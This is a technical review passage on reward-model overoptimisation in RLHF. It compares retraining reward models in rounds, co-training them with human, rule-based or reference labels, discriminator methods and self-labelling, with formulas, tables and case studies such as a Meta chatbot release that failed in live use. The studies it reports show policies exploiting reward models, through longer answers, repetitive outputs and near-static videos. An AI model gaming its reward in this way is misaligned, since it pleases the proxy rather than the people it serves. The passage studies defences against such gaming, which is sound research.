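| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round only; an equal sample from every round; all rounds pooled | All rounds pooled |
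| Which reward models to use | Newest only; mean score; lowest score; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Where the policy starts | Supervised checkpoint; previous policy; a point between earlier policies | Supervised checkpoint |

Every setting had eight random seeds except the combination of the latest comparisons, the newest reward model and a restarted policy, which had four.

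### Pooling labels and merging reward models

Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, though, the pooled reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives were trained on 1,000. Some of pooling's advantage probably comes from this extra data, although Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons may not apply to a different set-up. The study did not test a frozen reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, so it does not show whether four rounds of labelling are better than collecting all the labels at the start.

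A comparison across rounds does show the value of fresh labels. When trained on only the latest comparisons, the fourth-round reward model had as many labels as the first-round model, and both policies started from the same checkpoint. Yet the fourth-round policy's gold reward stayed positive at distances where the first-round policy's had collapsed. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' controlled test. Old comparisons are still worth keeping if a developer has enough compute to train on all of them, because they need no further labeling.

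Merging the reward models was meant to preserve earlier information without training on a growing dataset. The merged models had been trained on answers from different policies, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same comparisons. At 70 million parameters, neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their weights gave a significant gain over the newest model alone. One likely reason is that the older models had not trained on the current policy's answers and added their own errors. At 160 million parameters, taking the mean or lowest score worked much better and approached the results of pooling by the fourth round. Both of these methods require running every reward model during policy training, so pooling remains the simpler choice unless training the reward model takes most of the compute.

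### Why overoptimised policies did not recover

Restarting the policy from the supervised checkpoint worked better than continuing from the previous round's policy, although it discards that round's policy training. The continued policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth, although the reward model kept getting new labels. With a restarted policy, even a reward model trained on a fixed-size sample of comparisons gave better results each round.

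Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If overoptimisation has reduced sensible answers to one in 100,000, a corrected reward model will score them highly, but the policy will almost never produce one for it to score. The new labels also give little information about what a good answer would look like, because people or a gold model must choose between two answers with the same fault.

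The compromise was to start each round from a policy with weights between those of the previous round's initial and final policies. Its results improved from round to round on average, and improved more with the larger reward model, but it could not recover runs that had severely overoptimised. Neither this method nor the other alternative performed as well as restarting.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a similar practice for an agent that operates computers. Each round includes new demonstrations for tasks the agent still fails, and supervised training restarts from the same checkpoint so that earlier optimisation does not carry over. Success on the agent's reinforcement-learning tasks is checkable, so the paper is evidence about restarting rather than about reward models.

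These results count against adding up the gains of successive rounds, as Gao and colleagues' formula does. If the policy restarts each round, it keeps none of the distance it moved from its starting point, and only the reward model improves from round to round. But Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps, and the advantage the formula predicts depends on stopping early. Several short rounds might still work if each continues from a policy that has not yet overoptimised. A developer who tries this should keep the supervised checkpoint and return to it if independent measurements show a decline.

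### Diminishing gains and hidden disagreement

Most methods gained little after the third round. By then, the proxy and gold rewards were close on the answers the policy was producing, which left less to correct. Each new batch also made up a smaller share of the pooled data. The second round doubled the number of comparisons, but the fourth increased it by only a third. Restarting the policy also limits the gains, because every policy starts from the same point and trains for the same 6,000 steps.

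There is no general guarantee that repeated retraining will reach a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when a developer trains a policy on it and then retrains it on that policy's answers. A theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model, but only if small changes in the reward model lead to small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally does not meet this condition, since a slight change in the reward can make a very different policy optimal.

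The average scores also hid some remaining disagreement between the proxy and gold models. To detect it, the researchers rescaled both sets of scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(p,p')] + E[k(g,g')] - 2E[k(p,g)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are independent draws from the proxy scores, and $g$ and $g'$ are independent draws from the gold scores. The function $k$ measures how similar two scores are, from 1 when they are identical towards 0 as they move apart. One example is $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel.

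Suppose the gold scores are −1 for half the answers and 1 for the other half, while the proxy scores are −0.5 for 80 per cent of answers and 2 for the rest. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, but the squared discrepancy is 0.17. The highest proxy score is 2, compared with 1 for the gold scores, and a policy would have a strong incentive to write more of the answers that receive it.

In the experiment, the discrepancy fell at first as the policy's answers became more like those used to train the current reward model. It then rose again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. Retraining therefore extended the range in which the reward model was reliable, but optimisation could still push the policy beyond it.

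A low discrepancy does not prove that a reward model is good, because the measure compares the two sets of scores without matching them answer by answer. If the gold scores are symmetric around zero, a proxy that flips the sign of every score ranks the answers backwards but has the same distribution, so its discrepancy is zero. In the final round, training on only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low discrepancy, but pooling comparisons across rounds gave a higher gold reward. Developers who use this measure should also check how often the two models agree on which answer in a pair is better.

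### Reweighting old comparisons

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes retraining in rounds as effective but expensive and slow, mainly because people have to label the new answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose retraining without new labels. Their method gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to write.

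If $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the original answers and $\pi_i$ is the current one, a comparison between a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ has the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the winning answer has become four times as probable and the losing answer half as probable, the pair counts twice. The formula does not include the probability that a person prefers $y_w$, because that probability depends on the two answers and not on which policy wrote them. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the loss on pairs that the current policy would write.

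Weighting matters because a reward model cannot fit human preferences perfectly everywhere. If quality rises with response length and then falls, a linear model can fit only part of the curve well. Weighting makes it fit the lengths that the policy now produces. A model flexible enough to learn the whole curve would not need the weights if it had unlimited data.

With limited data, a few pairs can dominate. By a standard estimate, the weighted data are worth $n/(1+\chi^2)^2$ equally weighted pairs, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the original policy. At a chi-squared divergence of 99, the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments would be worth only about 28. Weighting also gives the reward model no information about a kind of answer that appears in none of the pairs.

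Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times as probable gets a weight of 1.014. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers from the policy, and each time they reset the KL penalty to measure from the current policy instead of the original one.

The method improved the results. On a Reddit summarization task, a gold reward model scored a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries higher than the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6 per cent after two reweightings, averaged over three seeds. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with a related algorithm, the rate rose from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 percentage points.

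Much of the improvement came from moving the starting point of the KL penalty, as a test with a single seed shows:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the optimiser and reward estimates reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighting | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweightings | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL penalty gained 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points and required no new reward model. This change also weakens the penalty on total drift, but reducing the coefficient in ordinary PPO did not match the full method. The remaining gain may come from retraining itself rather than from the weights, which were almost equal. Each retrained reward model will have somewhat different errors from the last one, which could stop the policy from exploiting the same fault for the whole run. Retraining on the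 same pairs without weights would test this explanation.

Before paying for another round of labels, a developer could therefore try the new KL penalty, with or without reweighting. But if the policy has started to produce answers unlike any in the old comparisons, the developer needs people to label those answers.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining in a Meta product with millions of users. The product lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of the underlying 70-billion-parameter model.

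After deploying each version, the team sampled recent conversations and asked trained annotators to rank alternative replies. The team trained reward models on the updated comparisons, then used the models to select training examples and provide the reward for reinforcement learning. It began training each new version with supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 rather than the previous chatbot, in line with Wolf and colleagues' advice to restart. The team also filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to rely on either.

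The team tested new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8 per cent rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4 per cent rise in how much active users engaged with them.

Version 12 failed in the live test, where regular use was almost unchanged and the engagement of active users fell by 2.9 per cent. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that, despite fresh labels in every cycle, the policy had overoptimised against a reward model that was unreliable on the policy's new replies.

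The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep the reward model's win rate below 65 per cent, ideally around 60. This limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain before people label its replies, which is consistent with the argument for short rounds. The next three versions followed the rule and engagement rose again. But the threshold is based on a few releases and one clear failure, so other developers would need to find their own.

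These tests measured the whole development cycle, during which the team also changed the training algorithm and added image generation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from retraining the reward model. Engagement is also only a proxy for what users want, since a character that people find hard to stop talking to would score well. Violations of the characters' instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent, but that does not show that people were better off for using the chatbot more.

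## Updating the reward model during policy training with outside evidence

When the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot overoptimised, the drop in engagement appeared only after users had tried it. Co-training can shorten that delay from weeks to a few training steps, but a bad update to the policy or the reward model then affects the other.

### The alternating loop

One pass through the loop has four steps:

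1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. An outside source labels some of them. People can compare two answers, or a rule can check an answer against a known solution. The developer can also pair the policy's answer with one from a reference dataset and label the reference answer as the better one.
3. The reward model takes one or more training steps on the labelled pairs, often mixed with older pairs.
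4. The updated reward model scores the policy's answers, and the policy takes a training step.

Some systems swap the last two steps, so the policy trains on scores that are one update old. The developer also has to decide how many updates to make to the reward model for each policy update, which of its weights can change, and which anchors to use.

The source of the labels matters most. A person or a rule evaluates the policy's answer itself. Pairing that answer with a reference answer involves no evaluation, so the reference is labeled as better even when it is worse. Most co-training experiments still use rules or reference data, which are practical for labeling at every step.

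### Co-training on simulated human choices

The closest evidence on human preferences comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a policy with 9 billion parameters and simulated people's choices with a much larger reward model trained on real human feedback. This simulator sampled each choice from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as people's are, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold model always chose the answer with the higher score. In the co-training runs, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, the simulator compared two of them, and the team updated the policy and the reward model trained alongside it after every 64 comparisons.

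With the same number of labels, retraining in rounds and co-training both produced much better policies than a frozen reward model. One version of co-training needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the frozen reward model's results with 200,000. This version also chose which answers to compare, using a hundred small networks attached to the reward model. Each network predicted the outcome of every possible comparison, and the simulator received the pair on which their predictions varied most. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from choosing informative pairs as well as from co-training. It is also weak evidence about retraining in rounds, because one round in this experiment used 25,600 comparisons. The paper's forecast of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels extrapolates far beyond the data.

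Fresh labels did not make co-training stable by themselves. In earlier versions of the method, the policy improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Keeping a checkpoint from before the drop, or lowering the learning rate, gave a weaker policy. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ to the policy's training signal. For each pair, the policy changes the log-probability of answer $y$ in proportion to

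$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ beats $y'$. If that probability is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the better answer gets a signal of 0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an invented value, the signals are 0.35 and −0.25. A plausible reason why this helps is that a negative signal makes an answer less probable without specifying what should replace it, and some of the probability may go to text that the policy has never produced and nobody has labelled. With the constant, each pair on balance makes the policy's existing answers more probable.

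The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so these results are for gold reward, not true quality.

### Mathematics with a checking rule

Hong and colleagues took their outside labels from a rule that checks final answers to mathematics problems. On a set of labelled solutions, the rule accepted 360, of which 345 were correct (96 per cent precision). But it accepted only 63 per cent of the 549 correct solutions (its recall), because it often fails to parse answers in unusual formats.

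The rule's rejections are therefore unreliable. In that test it rejected 738 solutions, and 204 of them (28 per cent) were correct. If these rejections had served as negative examples, the reward model would have learned to penalise many correct solutions. So the method uses only accepted solutions and has an assistant model corrupt them to create negative examples.

The policy trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a frozen reward model, the average reward rose to nearly 1.0, while accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58 per cent to below 52 per cent around step 120. In the co-trained run, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. These are the final average accuracies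 on five benchmarks:

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These are the means of the benchmark scores in the paper. Its own averages for the first two Qwen rows, 54.9 and 38.9 per cent, do not match those scores.)

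Co-training prevented the collapse, but it beat training on the rule alone by only about half a percentage point, a difference that might disappear with another random seed. A developer who has such a rule can train the policy on it directly, without a reward model, so the experiment is useful mainly as a test of whether updates can keep a reward model usable.

It is less clear why the updates worked. The wrong solutions in the training pairs were correct ones with altered endings, so they did not include whatever the policy wrote to exploit the reward model. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also stayed within half a point of 89.7 per cent. The updates may have made the reward model rely more on the final answer, or small changes in its scores may have stopped the policy from exploiting any one fault for long. Updating the reward model only on pairs from the starting policy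 would help distinguish these explanations.

The KL penalty did little to keep the policy close to its starting point. The algorithm resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in one iteration but not over the whole run. The penalty's coefficient was also small, at 0.001. The rule and the known answers were the fixed standards in this loop.

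### A verifier that earns reward for being right

*RL Tango* (2025) also trains on mathematics, but uses reinforcement learning for both models. Its reward model, called a verifier, is a language model that writes a judgment of each step in a solution and then gives an overall verdict. The verifier earns a reward when its verdict matches the known correctness of the final answer, plus some reward for following the required format. The policy earns a reward for a correct final answer and another for each step that the verifier approves.

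At first the policy's solutions were mostly wrong, and the verifier soon learned to label every solution incorrect. If 90 per cent of solutions are wrong, a verifier that does this is right 90 per cent of the time but gives the policy no useful signal. To counter this, each class was weighted in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, each correct solution then counts three times as much as a wrong one. The verifier also trained for 40 steps before its outputs affected the policy.

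After 200 policy steps, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent for a policy trained only on final answers. On the hardest benchmark, accuracy doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, but this was an increase from three correct answers to six. These gains are much larger than those of Hong and colleagues, probably because the verifier adds information about individual steps that the final answer lacks.

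However, the policy never depended heavily on the verifier. In the GRPO runs, the weight on the verifier's judgments started at 0.1 and fell to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. By the end, the policy was training almost entirely on whether its final answers were correct. The experiment therefore does not show that a co-trained verifier can withstand long optimisation.

*RL Tango* also tested a frozen verifier on a simpler task, joining the last letters of the words in a list. The policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up performing worse than one trained without a verifier. The verifier gave inaccurate feedback from the start, so the result shows the risk of using a poor verifier, not of freezing a good one.

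### Learning to recognise the reference data

When there is no rule for checking answers, developers can train the reward model to distinguish the policy's answers from reference answers. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a discriminator learns to tell a generator's samples from real data while the generator learns to make its samples harder to distinguish. In co-training, the policy is the generator and the reward model is the discriminator.

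Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* to train chat models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. The reward model learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the policy's. When they froze a reward model that had already trained on the starting policy's answers for two passes through the data, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The co-trained run showed no such failure over thousands of steps. A policy with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 with a language-model judge after co-training, compared with 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers. In almost all human evaluations, co-trained policies won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30 per cent. The researchers chose their checkpoints partly by answer length, so these scores do not rule out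 excessive length at other points in training.

A discriminator's score does not measure quality, as a short calculation shows. For a given prompt, let $\tau(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the reference data and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the policy. The reward model sees two answers, $a$ and $b$, one from each source. The chance that $a$ came from the data and $b$ from the policy is proportional to $\tau(a)\pi(b)$, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to $\tau(b)\pi(a)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the ratio of these two chances:

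$$r(a) - r(b) = \log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)} - \log\frac{\tau(b)}{\pi(b)}$$

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ideal discriminator gives a high score to an answer that is more common in the data than in the policy's output, whether or not the answer is good.

In this example, a prompt has one good answer and one poor one, and the good one makes up 80 per cent of the reference data. The middle column shows the good answer's score minus the poor one's. In the last column, half of the policy answers used to train the reward model come from earlier policies, which gave the good answer half the time.

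| How often the policy gives the good answer | Score difference, current answers only | Score difference, half older answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.77 | +2.01 |
| 80% | 0 | +0.77 |
| 95% | −1.56 | +0.42 |

When the policy gives the good answer more often than the data does, a discriminator trained only on current answers starts to favour the poor one. The policy then moves back towards the poor answer and may overshoot again. This oscillation is a familiar problem in GANs. Even if training settles, the policy gives the good answer only 80 per cent of the time, as the data does, because the reward model has learned which answers look like the data, not which are good. A person who compared the two answers directly would favour the good one every time.

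Older answers damp the oscillation, as the last column shows, and help the reward model keep penalising past faults. If the policy stops inventing facts for a while, a reward model trained only on current answers gets no new examples of them and may no longer penalise invented facts if they return. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each reward-model batch with recent but not current answers, paired with the original reference answers. The policy still trained only on its own new answers. This raised results on chat benchmarks by 1 to 2 percentage points with the same amount of reward-model training. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell below chance once during training, compared with six times without the older answers.

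If the discriminator is too strong, it can easily recognise everything the policy writes, so all the policy's answers get very low scores, and the small differences between them may be mostly noise. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.010 and 0.012 have the same effect as scores of 10 and 12. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows in a toy experiment that noise easily reverses the ranking when scores are this close.

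A discriminator can also be too weak. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one discriminator update per policy update can leave the reward noisy and easy to exploit. Its remedies are several discriminator updates per policy update, a store of older examples and a cap on extreme scores.

### Updating only when the policy is winning

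A system for live music offers a way to keep the two models in balance. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to play chords along with a melody without access to its upcoming notes. Frozen reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody. With those rewards, the policy learned to repeat a few safe chords. The researchers added a discriminator that estimates the probability $D$ that a chord sequence came from a collection of real songs, and gave the policy an extra reward of $-\log(1-D)$.

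The discriminator was updated once every five policy updates for the first 200 policy updates. After that, it was updated only when the extra reward had averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D = 0.63$, so the discriminator stayed frozen unless the policy was fooling it. It received only 27 updates in the remaining 800 steps.

With the discriminator, a measure of variety rose from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the real songs. The share of melody notes that fitted the chords also rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.7 per cent. Twelve experienced musicians found that the new system adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier one trained without a discriminator. The earlier system also used less varied training data, so these ratings do not isolate the discriminator's effect.

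The discriminator worked only in combination with the other rewards. When Wu and colleagues doubled its weight, the share of fitting notes fell to 45.6 per cent because the policy produced plausible chords that suited the melody less well. When they removed a set of hand-written rules, the policy exploited the remaining rewards with invalid sequences, even though the discriminator remained in training.

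### Video with two kinds of real example

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen reward model with co-training, with and without extra anchors. The policy is a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The reward model scores the partly finished result in the generator's internal format, before there are any frames. Gradients pass directly from the reward model into the policy, which makes exploitation very fast. Without an anchor, training against a frozen reward model blurred the videos within 15 training steps and ruined them within 100.

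An anchor slowed the decline. In a run with an anchor, the reward from the frozen model rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while the score for degree of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones.

The co-trained reward model learns from three kinds of video: generated ones, good real ones and poor real ones. For scores $r_{\text{gen}}$, $r_{\text{good}}$ and $r_{\text{poor}}$, its loss is

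$$\log\left(1+e^{r_{\text{gen}}-r_{\text{good}}}\right) + 0.5\,\log\left(1+e^{r_{\text{poor}}-r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

Both terms are the standard pairwise logistic loss. The first trains the reward model to score good real videos above generated ones, which it could do by detecting some harmless trace of the generator. The second compares real videos of different quality, so that shortcut doesn't work. It also still provides a useful training signal when generated videos become hard to tell from real ones.

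The policy trains towards a relative target, with the loss

$$\max(0,\ r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{gen}})$$

This loss is zero once a generated video scores as high as a good real video for the same prompt. The alternative was an absolute target of 0.9 on the reward model's 0-to-1 scale. The reward model scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55, so the policy never reached that target and every step pushed it to score higher. With the relative target, the loss was zero in 44 per cent of policy steps.

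The method also uses two anchors. The diffusion anchor continues the generator's original training on real videos. It also stabilises the reward model, which uses features from the generator's layers. The kernel anchor penalises differences between the reward model's internal features for a generated video and those for the matching good real video.

This table compares the main runs, using six measures from the video benchmark VBench for the average:

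| Training | Step | Degree of motion | Imaging quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 81.38 |
| Frozen reward model | 500 | 67.06 | 60.01 | 80.60 |
| Co-trained, absolute target, no kernel anchor | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 83.60 |
| The same run later | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 73.42 |
| Co-trained, relative target and both anchors | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 84.05 |

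The frozen run in the table differs from the one described above, and it lost imaging quality instead of motion. The co-trained run without the kernel anchor ended with almost static videos. Three of the six measures give higher scores for consistency between frames, and these scores rose as the co-trained run collapsed.

The averages overstate the successes. At its peak of 83.60, the run without the kernel anchor scored worse than the original generator on every measure except motion. The full method's gain also came entirely from motion, since its other five measures fell slightly on balance. The full method had taken at most about 300 policy steps, while the other run had taken 550 when it collapsed, so the table does not show that the full method would have stayed stable for as long. Two more runs of the full method, listed in the paper's appendix, averaged only 81.0 and 81.4, about the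 same as before training.

A narrower comparison is more convincing. Su and colleagues trained two policies for 100 steps from the same checkpoint, both without the kernel anchor. The degree of motion ended at 56.9 with the absolute target and 69.4 with the relative one, so no longer trying to raise the score once generated videos score as high as real ones does seem to help.

### Choosing the update ratio, weights and anchors

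These systems use very different update ratios:

| System | Reward-model updates per policy update | Reward-model training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 1 | 58,700 labelled solutions |
| *RL Tango* | 1 for every 3 | 40 steps |
| Chi and colleagues | 1 | One pass through the data |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 for every 5, then only when the policy is winning | None |
| Su and colleagues | 10 | 200 steps |

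The right ratio of reward-model updates to policy updates depends on how large the reward model is, how fast it learns and how hard its task is. In the video system, each reward-model update changes only a small network on top of the shared layers, so ten updates take little compute. A developer can judge the balance by measuring the reward model's accuracy on new pairs before training on them. When the labels come from reference data, accuracy near 100 per cent suggests that the reward model is too strong, while accuracy near 50 per cent means either that it is too weak or that the policy has come to match the data.

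Training the reward model before policy training also matters. When Chi and colleagues skipped this step, their 7-billion-parameter policy scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Restricting which weights can change helps preserve what the reward model has learned from people. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with an image reward model trained on human preferences and updated only the last two layers of the part that processes images. They updated it only when generated images scored higher on average than reference images, which they took as a sign of exploitation. When human judges compared how good the images looked, they preferred the results to those from a generator trained with a frozen reward model 70 per cent of the time. But the reward model's original biases did not disappear, and it still tended to sacrifice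 some image quality. The reference images came from another image generator, so training would have treated that generator's faults as desirable.

Some terms that resemble anchors move with the policy. Asghari and colleagues penalise the distance from a running average of the policy's past weights, which slows the policy but doesn't limit how far it can eventually drift. Hong and colleagues' resetting reference policy has the same limitation. The music system instead measures its KL penalty from a fixed model, and the video system keeps training on fixed real examples. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward model and a policy can adapt to each other and settle into a less obvious form of reward hacking. An anchor can limit this, but detecting it requires a measure of quality that neither model trains on.

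### How far the results apply to human preferences

In all these fields, a reward model that kept learning from the policy's answers was harder to exploit than a frozen one. This result probably carries over to human preferences, although several of the runs with frozen reward models used few of the available precautions. Hong and colleagues' run, for example, had a very weak KL penalty and no early stopping.

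Labels from people are less accurate than labels from a program that checks answers, because a confident explanation can persuade a person, but not a program, that a wrong number is right. If people then prefer the misleading answer, co-training quickly teaches the reward model to favour that style, and the policy produces more of it. Updating the reward model in separate rounds would eventually have the same effect, but it gives the developer time to inspect the labels before they affect the next policy.

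Human labels are also slow to collect. At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 comparisons take about 310 updates. If people needed an hour to label each batch, training would pause for about 13 days in total. Updating the reward model less often, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would reduce the delay.

Reference data avoids the delay but limits how much the policy can improve. It is a reasonable source of labels while the policy's answers are clearly worse than the reference answers. Once the policy writes a better answer, the label is wrong, and the reward model learns to penalise the improvement. The relative target in the video experiment avoids pushing the policy past the reference examples, but this also removes the incentive to improve on them. Human comparisons between two of the policy's own answers don't have this limit, as long as people can still tell which answer is better.

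## Updating the reward model on its own judgments

Training a reward model on its own labels avoids the wait for human comparisons and the limits of reference answers. After each batch, the reward model scores the policy's answers, then trains on pairs of them with the higher-scoring answer labeled as better. These labels take almost no effort to produce and always cover the policy's latest answers. But they add no outside evidence about which answer is better, so training on them can reinforce the reward model's mistakes.

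### How a guess becomes a certainty

In the South African example, the reward model gave the Ramaphosa answer a 73 per cent chance of winning. Suppose it now labels the pair itself. If it drew the winner at random, choosing the Ramaphosa answer 73 per cent of the time, training would on average change nothing. Each update is proportional to one minus the probability of the recorded choice, so the updates in the two directions cancel on average: $0.73 \times 0.27 - 0.27 \times 0.73 = 0$. But if the reward model always records the higher-scoring answer as the winner, every update raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer, which climbs towards 100 per cent without any new evidence.

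Training on one pair also changes the scores of other answers. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that answers vary independently in quality (variance 1) and length (variance 4), that both are normally distributed, and that people care only about quality. The reward model adds up the two features with weights $w = (1, 0.5)$, so it wrongly gives some credit for length. For each prompt it trains on its own best and worst answers, $x_b$ and $x_w$. The logistic loss changes the weights in proportion to

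$$(1-p)\,(x_b - x_w)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that $x_b$ wins. To keep the example simple, treat the step weight $1-p$ as constant.

The average difference between the two answers follows from the formula for selection on noise, extended to two features. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, an answer whose score is $s$ above average has features that are on average $\Sigma w\, s/(w^\top \Sigma w)$ above theirs. The best and worst scores differ on average by a fixed number of standard deviations, each equal to $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. The weights therefore move along

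$$\frac{\Sigma w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}} = \frac{(1,\ 2)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx (0.71,\ 1.41)$$

One step of this size takes the weights from $(1, 0.5)$ to about $(1.71, 1.91)$, and length now counts for more than quality. Further steps make the imbalance worse:

| Updates | Quality weight | Length weight | Standard deviation of scores | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 75% |
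| 1 | 1.71 | 1.91 | 4.2 | 63% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 3.74 | 7.8 | 59% |
| 3 | 2.39 | 5.67 | 11.6 | 57% |

A frozen reward model would keep the ratio of length weight to quality weight at 0.5 and still rank 75 per cent of pairs correctly. Correct outside labels would raise only the quality weight, because better answers are not longer than worse ones on average. A step of the same size on those labels would give weights of $(2, 0.5)$ and 85 per cent accuracy.

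The constant step weight overstates how fast the reward model's weights drift. In the real loss, the step weight is $1-p$, which shrinks as the gap between the scores grows, so the drift keeps slowing. With normally distributed features, the average self-labelled update still points along $\Sigma w$, as it does with a constant step weight.

Using only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers makes the labels more accurate but does not prevent the drift. With eight answers per prompt, the highest-scoring answer is better than the lowest-scoring one about 96 per cent of the time. It is also longer about 96 per cent of the time, so the reward model learns to reward length even though nearly all the labels are correct.

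The same self-labelling method can improve the reward model on one task and harm it on another, depending on how the answers vary. If the two variances were swapped, the same step would halve the ratio of length to quality from 0.5 to 0.25, and self-labelling would improve the reward model. If they were equal, the ratio would not change.

### R2M: self-labels and the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tested self-labelling in ordinary RLHF, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which a language model predicts each next token. One training step works as follows:

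1. The policy writes eight answers to each dialogue prompt, or four summaries of each post, and the system saves its final-layer hidden states.
2. The reward model scores each answer using both the text and these hidden states.
3. The policy trains on the scores.
4. The reward model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, using updated hidden states.

Training leaves most of the reward model's weights fixed. It updates only the scoring head, which turns the model's representation of an answer into a number, and a small module that reads the hidden states. The hidden states don't affect the score at first, but their share of the representation then rises to 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the experiment.

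The training loss is 70 per cent pairwise logistic loss and 30 per cent an entropy term, added because the scores within a group became almost identical late in training. The entropy term converts the group's standardised scores into probabilities and rewards the model for concentrating them on few answers. Because the scores are standardised first, multiplying them all by ten would leave the term unchanged, and the model can lower it only by making some answers stand out from the rest. Huang and colleagues describe this more loosely as widening the gaps between scores.

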